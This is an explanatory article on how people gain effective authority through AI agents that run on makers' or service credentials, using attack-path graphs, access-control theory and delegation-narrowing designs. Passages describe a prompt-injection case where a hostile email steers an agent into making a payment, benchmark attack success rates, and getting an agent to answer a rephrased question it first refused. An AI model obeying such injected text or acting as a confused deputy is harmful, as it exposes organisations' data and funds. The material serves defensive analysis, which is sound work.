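# Computing the effective authority of people who can trigger privileged AI agents

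## How a person can act through an agent that has more access than they do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what steps a goal requires and carries them out with tools, such as a database search or an email account. Organisations connect agents to their internal systems, where an agent often has more access than some of the people allowed to use it. Those people can use the agent to do things they could not do on their own. A person's effective authority is everything they can cause to happen, directly or through agents and other accounts, and it can be much broader than the permissions an administrator assigned them. Computing it requires following the links from person to agent to account to data. Security teams already do something similar when they look for attack paths in a company directory, but it is unclear how well their methods apply to agents.

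Suppose a company has a help-desk agent that any employee may ask routine questions, such as who sits in which office. A personnel officer built the agent and connected it to the company's database server with her own sign-in. She can read the payroll database on that server because her job requires it, but a clerk at the company cannot. If the clerk asks the agent what his manager earns and the agent runs the query, the server checks the personnel officer's permissions and returns the salary, without anyone having bypassed its access controls.

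A user who lacks some right can send a request to a program that has it, and the program exercises the right in response. Security researchers call this pattern, which is older than AI, the confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example of a FORTRAN compiler that had the right to write to a system directory because it kept its usage statistics there. A user told the compiler to write his debugging output to another file in that directory, which he had no right to touch, and the compiler overwrote it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure between two agents, only one of which has the permission. According to that paper, language models are especially prone to this failure because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

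### Whose permissions the downstream system checks

An identity is an account that a system can authenticate (confirm that whoever is signing in is who they claim to be) and give permissions to. People, programs and agents can all have identities. A permission is the right to do a certain kind of thing to a certain resource, such as reading the payroll database. Invocation means causing an agent to run, which a person, a program or another agent can do. The run-as identity is the identity the agent uses to access the downstream system, here the database server. In the payroll case, the clerk invokes the agent and the maker's account is the run-as identity. Three settings for the run-as identity are common.

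Under on-behalf-of access, the downstream system checks the permissions of the person using the agent. In Microsoft's version, the user signs in and the application receives a token, a signed digital pass that represents the user. The database does not accept this token, so the application sends it to Microsoft's sign-in service with proof of its own identity. It gets back a second token, which the database accepts and which still represents the user. The user's roles never transfer to the application, a rule Microsoft says is meant to stop users gaining access they should not have. The application also needs authorisation, according to Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics*, so a request succeeds only if both the user and the application have the right to make it. With this setting, the server rejects the clerk's question about salaries.

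When an agent uses maker credentials, it acts with the access of the person who built it, no matter who is using it, and the downstream system checks the maker's permissions. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no code, lets makers choose this setting for an agent's tools. Microsoft warns that an end user might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits, but Copilot Studio offers both maker and end-user credentials by default. Microsoft advises makers to use maker credentials only for low-risk purposes, and gives the examples of a weather forecast and the support number for a postal code. It advises them to require users to sign in wherever only certain people should see the data.

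Makers have understandable reasons for choosing maker credentials anyway. Duffy (2026), writing on a Microsoft support forum, wanted his colleagues to get answers that included data from ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests. He thought it was enough that his own access was read-only, and switching the tool to maker credentials solved his problem. Administrators can forbid maker credentials. A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio gave 25 August 2026 as the general release date for that control, which is off by default. When it is on, every tool call needs a live user to sign in, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working.

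A shared service account is an identity that belongs to a program and that one or more agents use for everybody. The downstream system checks the service account's permissions instead of the user's, just as with maker credentials. For background work, there may be no user to check. Microsoft's guidance gives the example of an agent that summarises system events overnight, but it tells developers not to use such an identity to bypass users' permissions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that does this by running an assistant for its developers on credentials that give access to all its source code. A developer with no access to some of the code can ask the assistant to fetch it. An intruder who takes over that developer's account can do the same without exploiting a software flaw.

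Sharing an account also makes it harder to tell who did what, which is one reason Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for every agent. Agents built in Copilot Studio now get one automatically. A dedicated identity helps with accountability, but it does not by itself reduce what the clerk can do. When an agent uses rights that an administrator gave directly to its identity, the database still checks the agent's permissions and not the clerk's.

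Agents also delegate, which means they pass a task, and some authority to carry it out, to another party. The run-as identity can change each time. For example, a help-desk agent might hand a request to an automated workflow that runs on somebody else's stored connection, and the access decision may then not depend on who typed the request.

### Why each fact passes review

Per-identity reviews, in which a reviewer lists one identity's permissions and checks whether each is justified, are standard practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations in its security catalogue to review the privileges they have assigned, confirm they are still needed, and remove or reassign them where necessary. In Entra, Microsoft's cloud directory, access reviews cover group membership, application access and role assignments. The reviewer may be a named person, the group's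 owner or the user under review, and reviews can repeat weekly, monthly, quarterly or yearly.

In the payroll case, such a review would show that the clerk may use the help-desk agent, which is meant for everyone. It would also show that the maker has read access to payroll, which her job requires. A reviewer who also checked the agent's settings would find a connection that the maker set up on purpose, using an option the platform offers. Each reviewer would be right to approve what they were asked to check, but no entry would show that the clerk can read payroll through the agent.

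Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, bases his argument on a similar case, with an employee, a Copilot Studio agent and a maker who has access to sensitive cloud resources. He writes that reviewers who check settings can learn which people have access to an agent, whose connection it runs on and how much that person's account permits. In his view, though, they generally cannot combine these facts when several products are involved, or track how the identity changes from one step to the next. Shamir works for SpecterOps, which sells a tool for doing this, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But Microsoft, whose own products include the reviews, also advises organisations to analyse permissions in aggregate, because several reasonable roles can combine into a harmful chain. The logic of the payroll case does not depend on either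 company. A careful person with all three records open could spot the problem in a minute, but the records are kept in different places and managed by different people, and a large organisation has a great many of them.

Access reviews do follow some chains of access. Microsoft's documentation says that Entra flattens nested groups, so a person who belongs to a group inside another group appears in the review as an individual user. The link from the clerk to the maker, however, runs through an agent's connection settings rather than through group membership. Each review also uses a snapshot of access taken when it starts. If the maker then moves to a job with wider access, everyone allowed to use her agent could gain wider access the same day, with no change to their own entries.

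### Attack paths in a company directory

Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access on networks of Windows computers, and it is the default in large organisations. Attack-path analysis turns its contents into a graph whose nodes are accounts, security groups and computers. Permissions and other forms of control become directed links between nodes, called edges. An edge means that whoever controls the first node can gain or use something at the second. An account with administrator rights on a computer has an edge to that computer. A computer where somebody is logged in has an edge to that person's account, because the computer holds what it needs to act as that person. An attack path is a chain of edges from a starting identity to something worth protecting.

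The idea took its present form in *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), which came out of work at Microsoft. The paper describes the "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder takes over one computer, uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over others, and repeats the process. In a small example, an employee called Alice is logged in to her desktop computer and belongs to a project group that has administrator rights on a test machine. Whoever controls the desktop can therefore reach the test machine in three steps. Removing Alice from the group deletes one edge and puts the test machine out of reach.

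The Heat-ray paper studied an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, where an intruder could start from almost any machine and go on to many others. It attributes this to "locally reasonable decisions" to grant privileges, which together produced a risk that nobody had the tools to see. Heat-ray searched for small sets of edges whose removal would break the graph apart. People in the field now use the term "choke point" for an edge that many attack paths share, so that removing it cuts them all. With the changes Heat-ray proposed, the number of machines from which a large snowball attack could start fell by 96%. This result comes from one organisation, chosen because its data was available, though the paper says many others are probably in a similar state.

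One of Heat-ray's modelling choices also matters for agents. Logins are temporary, but Heat-ray discarded their times and treated every login from the observation period, typically a week, as if it would recur. This is an over-approximation, an analysis that includes everything that might happen and also some things that cannot. Dunagan and colleagues accepted these impossible cases because a defence that holds in the worst case also holds in the actual one.

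BloodHound made the method common. Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released it as a free tool at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2016. Their talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016), presented it as a replacement for the tedious manual work of gathering credentials, checking which machines they open, moving on and starting again. The first version had only three types of node and edge, as its creators recall in SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1*, and it mapped existing relationships. In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins quotes John Lambert's 2015 remark: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." A per-identity review is a list in this sense. SpecterOps has since extended BloodHound to Microsoft's agents.

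The usual BloodHound query searches for a path to Tier Zero, the identities and systems that give control of the whole organisation to anyone who controls them. In Active Directory, the best-known member is the Domain Admin account. The query returns a chain of named nodes and edges, or nothing if no chain exists. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a fragment of one, in which account A has administrator rights on computer B and account C has a session there. BloodHound returns the path with the fewest hops. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is because fewer hops leave an attacker fewer chances to fail or be noticed. Reachability means only that at least one path exists from one node to another.

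### The question for agents

The payroll database is not in Tier Zero, because reading it doesn't give anyone control of the company. A search for paths to Domain Admin would therefore miss it. According to SpecterOps (2025), work on attack paths almost always concentrates on the most highly privileged identities. Computing effective authority requires a wider search that treats every resource as a possible target.

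So the problem is this: given the configuration of people, agents and identities, compute each person's effective authority. For a single step it can be written compactly. Let P(i) be the permissions of identity i. For an agent a, let T(a) be the actions its tools can perform, and let r(a, u) be the run-as identity when person u invokes it. Then

E(u) = P(u) ∪ ⋃ₐ [ T(a) ∩ P(r(a, u)) ]

where the union runs over all the agents that u may invoke. With on-behalf-of access the run-as identity is u, and the second term adds nothing to P(u). With maker credentials it adds whatever the tools can do and the maker may do, and with a service account whatever the tools can do and the service account may do. An agent whose tools have different settings needs one such term per tool. Where agents can invoke other agents, the rule has to run again from each agent newly reached, until a round adds nothing.

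T(a) distinguishes this formula from the directory graphs. In Heat-ray, an edge means control, so whoever has Alice's account can do anything Alice can. The clerk does not control the maker's account in that way. If the agent's only tool looks up office numbers, he gets only office numbers, even if the maker can read every salary in the company. Drawing a plain edge from the agent to its maker will therefore overstate his reach, but omitting the edge will miss the payroll case. E(u) covers what the configuration permits, whether or not the model would refuse a particular request. An agent might refuse to answer a question about a manager's pay and then answer a rephrased one.

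Prompt injection is a separate problem, though the two often appear together. In prompt injection, an outsider steers an agent by placing text where the agent will read it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, and the payment goes through on a valid credential, though the user never asked for it. In the payroll case, the request comes from an authenticated clerk who intends it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent acting on a command from a genuine source that lacks permission for the resource. A perfect filter against hostile text would not change what the clerk can access through the agent. Switching the agent to on-behalf-of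 access would block him from payroll, but a hostile email could still steer the agent into misusing its current user's permissions.

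## What theory says can be computed

The formula for effective authority assumes a fixed configuration. In practice, people share agents, connect them to new systems and receive new roles, and any of these changes can open a new route to the payroll database. An analyst may therefore want to know both what a person can do today and what they could ever do. Computer scientists have studied the second question since the 1970s, and the answer depends on how freely users can change the system.

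### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer system as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, meaning a user or program that can act, and each column for an object, such as a file. A cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a short list of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. In the paper's example, a process named Sam creates a file and becomes its owner, which lets Sam give another process, Joe, the right to read it.

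The safety question is whether a given subject can ever acquire a given right to a given object. Harrison and colleagues proved that it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) retraces the proof, which builds a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program on an unlimited tape, inside the access matrix. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, the rights in the matrix record what is written there, and each command performs one step of the program. Creating a subject makes the tape longer. A chosen right appears in the matrix only if the program halts, so an algorithm for safety could also determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had already shown to be impossible.

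Some restrictions make the question decidable. If no command can create anything, the table has a fixed size. With s subjects, o objects and k rights, there are at most 2^(s·o·k) possible tables, so a program could in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single primitive operation, but conceded that such systems are "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 paper's proof of how hard the single-operation case is. Safety remains undecidable in monotonic systems, where commands can add rights but never remove them, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

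It is still possible to analyse a particular system. Harrison and colleagues drew a comparison with programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but a designer can still prove that the grammar of one language is not. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners may pass on rights as they choose. For one well-known scheme of that type, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input size.

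### The take-grant model

In the same year as the undecidability proof, Jones, Lipton and Snyder analysed a system with a few fixed rules in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976). They remarked that protection primitives look simple but "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". Their take-grant model is a graph in which nodes are subjects or passive objects and each edge lists the rights one node has over another. Two of the rights, take (t) and grant (g), are special. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) gives four rules for changing the graph.

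- Take: a subject with t over a node can copy any right which that node has over a third.
- Grant: a subject with g over a node can give it any right the subject has over a third.
- Create: a subject can make a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights it has over another node.

The sharing question is whether a subject p can ever get a certain right over q. When every node is a subject, p can get the right if some subject already has it and a chain of edges marked t (take) or g (grant) connects that subject to p. The direction of the edges makes no difference. Snyder shows how rights can pass backward along a grant edge. Suppose a can grant rights to c, and a wants a right that c has over b. Then a creates a new object, keeps both t and g over it, and gives c the right to grant to it. If c grants its right over b to the object, a can take that right from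 the object.

Checking whether a chain connects two nodes requires visiting each node and edge at most once, so the time needed grows linearly with the size of the graph. Passive objects complicate the conditions because they cannot apply rules themselves, but the test still takes linear time.

The test assumes that every subject cooperates fully. Snyder also analysed theft, in which nobody who has the right will grant it, and worked out the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to move. An agent that exists to answer requests will usually cooperate, so a useful computation of effective authority assumes cooperation from agents but not from other people. If it assumed everyone's cooperation, it would report that a clerk can read payroll simply because a personnel officer could email him the salary list, which the officer will not usually do.

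### Agents that create agents

When all settings on an organisation's agents are frozen, the problem is easier than in either model because no rights move. The analyst only has to find out which agents a person can cause to run and under which identities. Once makers can share agents and attach connections under fixed platform rules, the problem looks more like take-grant, though only loosely, because real platforms put conditions on sharing that take-grant cannot express.

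The question can remain decidable even when agents create other agents. Take-grant allows unlimited creation, and its sharing question can still be answered in linear time. The question can become undecidable when creation is combined with commands that can test for arbitrary combinations of rights. An agent that can run code and use an administrator's interface may create agents and edit permissions according to any program. Predicting every permission that could result is then as hard as the general safety question.

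Restricting how new subjects are created is one way to make the analysis tractable. Sandhu (1991) showed that take-grant is one of the efficiently decidable cases of his more general schematic protection model. Work on that model has studied rules that ensure a new subject starts with no more rights than its creator has, and that prevent types of subject from creating each other in a cycle. A platform could impose similar rules on agents.

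An analyst who cannot change the platform can over-approximate instead. If an agent may edit permissions, the analyst treats it as already having every permission it could hand out. A single node with the most access any new agent could receive can represent all the agents that an existing one might create. This makes the graph finite again, but it includes access that may never be granted.

### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

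Mark Miller and colleagues distinguished a subject's permissions, which let it act directly, from its authority, which also includes what it can cause through others. Effective authority is authority in this sense, so the clerk has the authority to read payroll without having the permission.

The 1976 safety paper contains an example of the difference. Harrison and colleagues describe an "indirect" read, in which one subject may read a file if it has a special right over a second subject that can read the file. They model this as a command that enters the read right for the first subject in the table and immediately deletes it. They insist that the command is not empty, because the subject briefly had access. But the table is the same before and after the command, so a per-identity review of it at either time would not find that access.

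Norman Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with the compiler case, and *Proof-of-Continuity* turns it into a formal definition. Let Priv(x) be the set of privileges of x, each written as an operation o on a resource r. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), U sends D a request, and D executes (o, r) as a consequence.

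The payroll case meets all four conditions. So does a help-desk agent that uses a right the clerk lacks to reset the clerk's own forgotten password, which may be what the organisation wants. The definition does not include whether anyone intended the result. Software that looks for these conditions can therefore list what people can do beyond their permissions, but somebody still has to decide which of those things are acceptable.

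### Effective authority as a fixed point

The formula for a single step needs extending to chains, in which one agent invokes another and the identity may change along the way. To do this, count "invoke agent a" as an action like any other, and let the caller i in the run-as identity r(a, i) be any identity, not only a person. For a person u, build a set X of pairs (i, α), each meaning that u can cause action α under identity i. Two rules are enough:

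1. For every α in P(u), put (u, α) in X.
2. Whenever X contains (i, invoke a), let j = r(a, i) and add (j, α) for every α in T(a) ∩ P(j).

Apply the second rule until it adds nothing new. Effective authority is then

E(u) = { α : (i, α) is in X for some identity i }.

Suppose the help-desk agent can also invoke a reporting agent, which reads employment contracts using its caller's permissions (on-behalf-of access). The clerk starts with his own permissions, including the right to invoke the help-desk agent. The first round adds the ability to read payroll and invoke the reporting agent, because the help-desk agent runs as the personnel officer. The second round adds the contracts. On-behalf-of access doesn't keep the clerk from reaching them, because the help-desk agent has already replaced his identity with the officer's. The third round adds nothing, so the computation stops. Whether this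 happens on a real platform depends on which identity the platform passes to the second agent.

The procedure always ends if the sets of identities and actions are finite. With n identities and m actions, there are at most n·m pairs. Every round except the last adds at least one pair, and no round removes any. This argument requires both that the sets are finite and that pairs are never removed. The monotonic systems in the Purdue notes also only add rights, but they can create new subjects without limit, and safety is undecidable for them.

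The result is called the least fixed point, the smallest set that the rules leave unchanged. Requiring the smallest set matters when agents invoke each other in a loop. Suppose two agents can invoke each other, but the clerk cannot reach either of them. A set containing both would still satisfy the second rule, because each agent's presence would justify the other's. Starting from the clerk's own permissions and adding only what follows from the rules keeps both agents out.

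The argument fails if gaining one permission can take away another, because a later round might then remove a permission that an earlier round added. Rules against conflicts of interest have this effect, such as a rule that the person who creates a supplier may not also approve its invoices. An analyst can leave such rules out and accept an over-approximation, or check them separately once the fixed point is known.

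### Paths that add and paths that narrow

The same drawing of people and agents can mean two very different things. Take a user who can invoke agent A, which can invoke agent B, and suppose that the agents' tools can use everything their identities have access to:

- User: {calendar, tickets}
- Agent A: {tickets, wiki}
- Agent B: {tickets, payroll}

If each agent acts with its maker's credentials, the user's effective authority is the union of the three sets, {calendar, tickets, wiki, payroll}. If each step can only narrow the authority it receives, the authority that reaches B is the intersection, {tickets}. The user already had access to tickets, so their effective authority is still {calendar, tickets}. Adding an agent to the end of the chain can only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection.

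On-behalf-of access works by intersection. In Microsoft's version, both the user and the application must have the right. A search that treats every edge as a transfer of control will therefore report that this user has payroll access even when the path could never provide it. Most organisations will have both on-behalf-of edges and edges that transfer control, so the analysis has to distinguish them.

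In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) took over a sub-agent at the end of a delegation chain and counted the actions it could reach, using 2,000 randomised scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when agents passed on the same credential unchanged, but only 1.5 on average when a broker narrowed the credential at each hop. These figures follow almost directly from the design, because a narrowed credential permits exactly the actions the task includes. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

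The paper's survey of existing software gives a better indication of which rule to expect. It covered LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, by running it, and two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, by inspecting their code. None of the three limited delegated access by default. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, offer partial protection but do not narrow access at each hop. An organisation that wants the intersection rule will usually have to add it.

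### Delegation models that enforce narrowing

Several 2026 designs would stop privileges from growing between steps while agents run. In the simplest form, each step's privileges must be a subset of the previous step's. *Proof-of-Continuity* proves the immediate consequence that no later step can use a privilege missing at the start. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's authority as the intersection of the capability sets along its chain, leaving out any that have expired. Tallam argues that the design is correct but gives no formal proof, and tested the core of the policy engine but not a full system with live agents.

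Computing effective authority would be easy if every action in an organisation passed through a correct system of this type, because nobody could do anything through an agent that they could not do themselves. The detailed proposals show that this guarantee depends on many conditions.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to authorisation systems that already decide access by following links in a graph, such as "may view the folder this document is in". An agent may view a resource only if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation and a chain of delegations leads to it from a human who may view the resource. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, prove that every access their system grants to an agent traces back to such a human. In tests on synthetic data resembling Google Drive and Slack, with about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check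 took under seven milliseconds, although the mean was 2.2 times as long as without the agent layer. Following delegation links is evidently practical at that size, at least when checking one agent and one resource at a time.

But the theorem guarantees only that some permitted human exists, who need not be the person making the request. Suppose the clerk and the personnel officer both delegate to the same help-desk agent. The check takes only an agent, a permission and a resource, so the officer's delegation would let the clerk's question pass too. Giving each user a separate agent identity would close this gap. Ibrahim and Li also leave each organisation to define what counts as a narrower scope at each hop.

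Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, tie every request to the delegation path it came by. Each delegation has a scope, and an agent may do at most what all the scopes along the path allow, though it may be allowed less at a given moment. In their example, a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C, and C may read and write a resource. When a monitor reports that A's security has degraded, the policy withdraws C's write access on that path but leaves its read access, even though C's own credentials have not changed. Khan and Syed argue that five security properties hold, assuming the delegation records are genuine and no tool call bypasses the check. They did not implement the design or take any measurements.

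Intersecting permissions is not enough to prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent that may both read confidential documents and send external email can leak a document. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this with scopes that list permitted resources, actions and types of data, along with pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. Delegation intersects the permissions but takes the union of the prohibitions, so a sub-agent inherits every ban that applied earlier in the chain.

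Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one hop to the next, provided each agent inherits the record of how much of a shared risk budget its predecessors have used. Muruaga also proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome. This result holds only if the list of banned pairs covers every such outcome and stays fixed during the session, and if the system checks actions one at a time.

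In tests, all 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight hops, matched the model's predictions. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. The theorem depends heavily on a complete list, and with one pair missing, 39.9% of these attempts succeeded. Of the 510 attacks that aimed at direct harm, 60.4% got through even with the complete list, because a single permitted action was enough. On another benchmark, the success rate on legitimate tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 when a simulated human could approve some actions. Muruaga acknowledges that splitting an attack across two sessions also gets past the check.

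The example of confidential documents and email also shows a limit of E(u). E(u) lists single actions, so an auditor who reads it one entry at a time could approve both actions.

### Why separate paths must stay separate

An agent often receives delegations from several sources, and a system should compute the authority along each path separately. Pooling the delegations first can grant permissions that no single path allows. Suppose a user lets agent A read a contract and lets agent B edit it. Both pass work to agent C, but A delegates only editing and B delegates only reading. The path through A gives {read} ∩ {edit} and the path through B gives {edit} ∩ {read}. Both are empty, so C should be able to do nothing. If the system instead pools everything the user granted and everything C received, both sets are {read, edit}, and their intersection lets C read and edit the contract.

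The correct calculation takes the intersection along each path first and the union afterwards:

D = ⋃ over paths π of ( ⋂ over edges e in π of C(e) )

where C(e) is the scope of edge e and D is everything that the agent at the end can do on one path or another. An auditor can use this union, because a user can send one request by one path and the next by another. A system that checks requests as they arrive should not. If it lets the clerk's request draw on a delegation that came from the personnel officer, it recreates the confused deputy. Khan and Syed accordingly evaluate each request against its own path, and *Proof-of-Continuity* lets an agent carry several sources of authority but never merges them.

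The formula can be computed without listing every path, because a permission survives a path exactly when every edge on the path includes it. To check whether C can read the contract, an analyst can keep only the edges whose scope includes reading and see whether C is still reachable. Repeating this for each permission gives the same answer as the formula, and each check takes time proportional to the size of the graph. This method fails for rules that depend on a path's history, such as Muruaga's banned pairs and shared budgets.

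### Delegation and the flow of information

All of these calculations trace who can make an agent act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes this delegation graph from a second graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. Some systems appear in both graphs. For example, an agent may have permission to read an email inbox, and the text in that inbox may influence what the agent does next.

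Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, build a defence on the second graph. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status taken from Ben's report. Ben's report affects what the agent writes, but a search of the delegation graph from Ben would not reach the record, because he neither delegated nor invoked anything. Their rule allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission for it, so the update goes ahead only if Ava and Ben may both make it. They prove that the rule prevents escalation if, among other conditions, the system accurately records every input that influences the model. Their evidence comes from small formal models, and their benchmark runs covered only actions that read data.

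Neither graph can replace the other. The delegation graph shows in advance that the clerk can get his manager's salary by asking the help-desk agent. But if the personnel officer's own agent posts a salary summary in a channel the clerk can read, the clerk learns the figures without invoking any agent, and only the information graph shows that path. An auditor can build the delegation graph from configuration alone, but the exact set of people who influenced an action is not determined until the agent has run. An audit in advance would have to over-approximate that set, for example by counting everyone who can write to anything the agent reads.

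## Which links between people, agents and identities belong in the graph

The rules for computing effective authority take the graph's edges as given. A missing edge can hide authority that people have, and an edge that confers too much overstates the authority of everyone who can reach it. BloodHound's OpenGraph feature lets users add their own kinds of node and edge, but Robbins warns in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025) that it "doesn't design your data model for you". For each kind of edge, someone has to decide which configuration fact justifies it and what a person gains by following it.

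A graph can also record facts that path searches ignore. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a free tool that loads data from Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), into BloodHound. Only 36 of the tool's 156 kinds of edge are traversable, which means that a search for attack paths may follow them. Roughly, an edge is traversable if following it gives an attacker a new identity. Permission to decrypt data with a key isn't traversable, because it gives the attacker only data. Effective authority has to include such permissions, or it would leave out the clerk's access to payroll, which gives the clerk no new identity either. The calculation should count them as the last step of a path.

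### Links from people to agents

A "may invoke" edge runs from a person to an agent. It usually comes from the list of people and groups the maker shared the agent with, but access can also depend on where the maker published it. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of an agent in the chat program Slack that answers questions about tickets in the project-tracking system Jira. If every Slack user can reach the agent, so can guest subcontractors who normally see only a few channels. Some agents require no sign-in, so anyone with the link can use them. The graph needs a node for an anonymous caller, with an edge to each of these public agents. Shamir calls such an agent an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge" if it also uses maker credentials.

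Invoking an agent gives a person T(a) ∩ P(r(a, u)), the operations that the agent's tools expose and that the run-as identity may also perform. The person can make any request but is limited to the tools the maker chose.

A "may edit" edge means that someone can change the agent's instructions or tools, for example because the maker added them as a co-author. According to BeyondTrust, Copilot Studio keeps each agent's definition in Dataverse, a database that Microsoft's low-code products share. Veza, which sells another graph of access rights, traces the Dataverse security roles that govern each agent. An analyst looking for editors may therefore have to check those roles as well as the list of co-authors.

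Editing an agent gives a person more authority than invoking it, because an editor can change T(a). Shamir points out that a co-author may be able to change what an agent does while it still uses another person's credentials. Let K(a) be the set of all operations that the agent's existing connections could perform, whether or not they are currently exposed as tools. An editor who can also run the agent can reach K(a) ∩ P(r(a, u)). This includes everything an invoker can reach and often much more, but usually less than the maker's whole access, because the connections cover only certain systems.

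AWS has a similar distinction for Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand under an assigned role. A role is an identity that people and programs can temporarily take on. SpecterOps has separate edges for the right to invoke a function and the right to replace its code. Somebody who can replace the code can make the function do anything its role permits, while invoking it only runs what its author programmed.

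Even with on-behalf-of access, a person who edits an agent's instructions may also influence what it does when a colleague next uses it, and it will then act with the colleague's permissions. The graph should show this as an edge from the agent to each of its users. This edge is best kept separate from the edges for maker credentials, because the edit has no effect until the colleague runs the agent.

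An "owns" edge records that someone is listed as an owner. SpecterOps' *AZOwns* defines BloodHound's edge for ownership in Entra this way, for objects such as groups, devices and service principals (the identities of applications). An owner's powers depend on the product, but an owner can usually edit an agent and decide who else may use it, so the graph can treat an owner as an editor who may also create new "may invoke" edges. Ownership does not show whose access the agent uses, because an agent with a new owner may still run on connections that its original maker set up.

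### Links from agents to identities

An "acts as" edge runs from an agent to the identity it runs as. The edge comes from the agent's credential setting, so an agent whose tools have different settings needs several of these edges. The edge has a fixed target if the agent uses maker credentials or a service account, but not if it uses on-behalf-of access. Each edge should grant only the operations that the tool exposes.

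A stored connection is a saved sign-in to another system, such as a database or an email account. The edge for it depends on the agent's settings, which show which connection the agent uses, and the connection's record, which shows which account it signs in with. It helps to give the connection its own node between the agent and the account, because several agents may use the same connection, and a maker may be able to share it with a colleague who then builds another agent on it. An analyst can then see everything that depends on the connection and cut all those paths by removing it.

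In Entra, an agent can also have its own identity, made from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) advises organisations to find out who controls these identities, how they authenticate and what they can access. The blueprint affects all three. According to Microsoft, agent identities have no credentials, and the blueprint holds the credentials used to get their tokens. Whoever controls the blueprint can therefore authenticate as any of its agents. Datadog Security Labs showed that this works even for agents in another organisation's Entra directory.

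The "controls a blueprint" edge leads from a person to the blueprint, and other edges lead from the blueprint to every agent identity linked to it. These edges confer much more than invocation, because somebody who can authenticate as the agent does not need its tools. T(a) therefore drops out of the formula, and the person gains everything the agent identity may do. Datadog Security Labs warns that this design can increase the damage from one compromise, since a single blueprint can have many linked identities, each with its own privileges.

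Semperis reports that agent identities can also inherit permissions granted to their blueprint's own identity, which exists in each directory where an organisation uses the blueprint. Entra applies the inherited permissions when it issues a token. A per-identity review that lists only the permissions assigned directly to an agent would miss them.

### Links to other agents and workflows

A "calls another agent" edge runs from one agent to a second agent that it can invoke. The edge is based on a setting that lists the second agent among the first one's tools or permits the two to communicate. As with the help-desk and reporting agents, the authority this gives depends on which identity the platform passes along, so the edge needs a label for that identity.

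A workflow is a fixed series of automated steps, such as a flow in Microsoft's Power Automate. A "triggers a workflow" edge runs from a person or an agent to the workflow, and may be based on a permission to run the workflow or on the event that starts it. If a flow starts whenever an email arrives in a certain inbox, everyone who can send email there can trigger it. Shamir notes that a flow can also start child flows that have their own stored connections.

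BloodHound already has a similar edge for GitHub, where programmers store code and run automated workflows. A GitHub workflow can obtain a token that a cloud provider accepts. SpecterOps' *GH_CanAssumeIdentity* treats the edge from the code repository to the cloud identity as traversable, because anyone who can run workflows in the repository can get such a token. Triggering a Power Automate flow may give a person less authority. If a flow only sends a weekly report, the person who starts it can only cause that report to be sent, unless they can also change the flow's inputs or steps.

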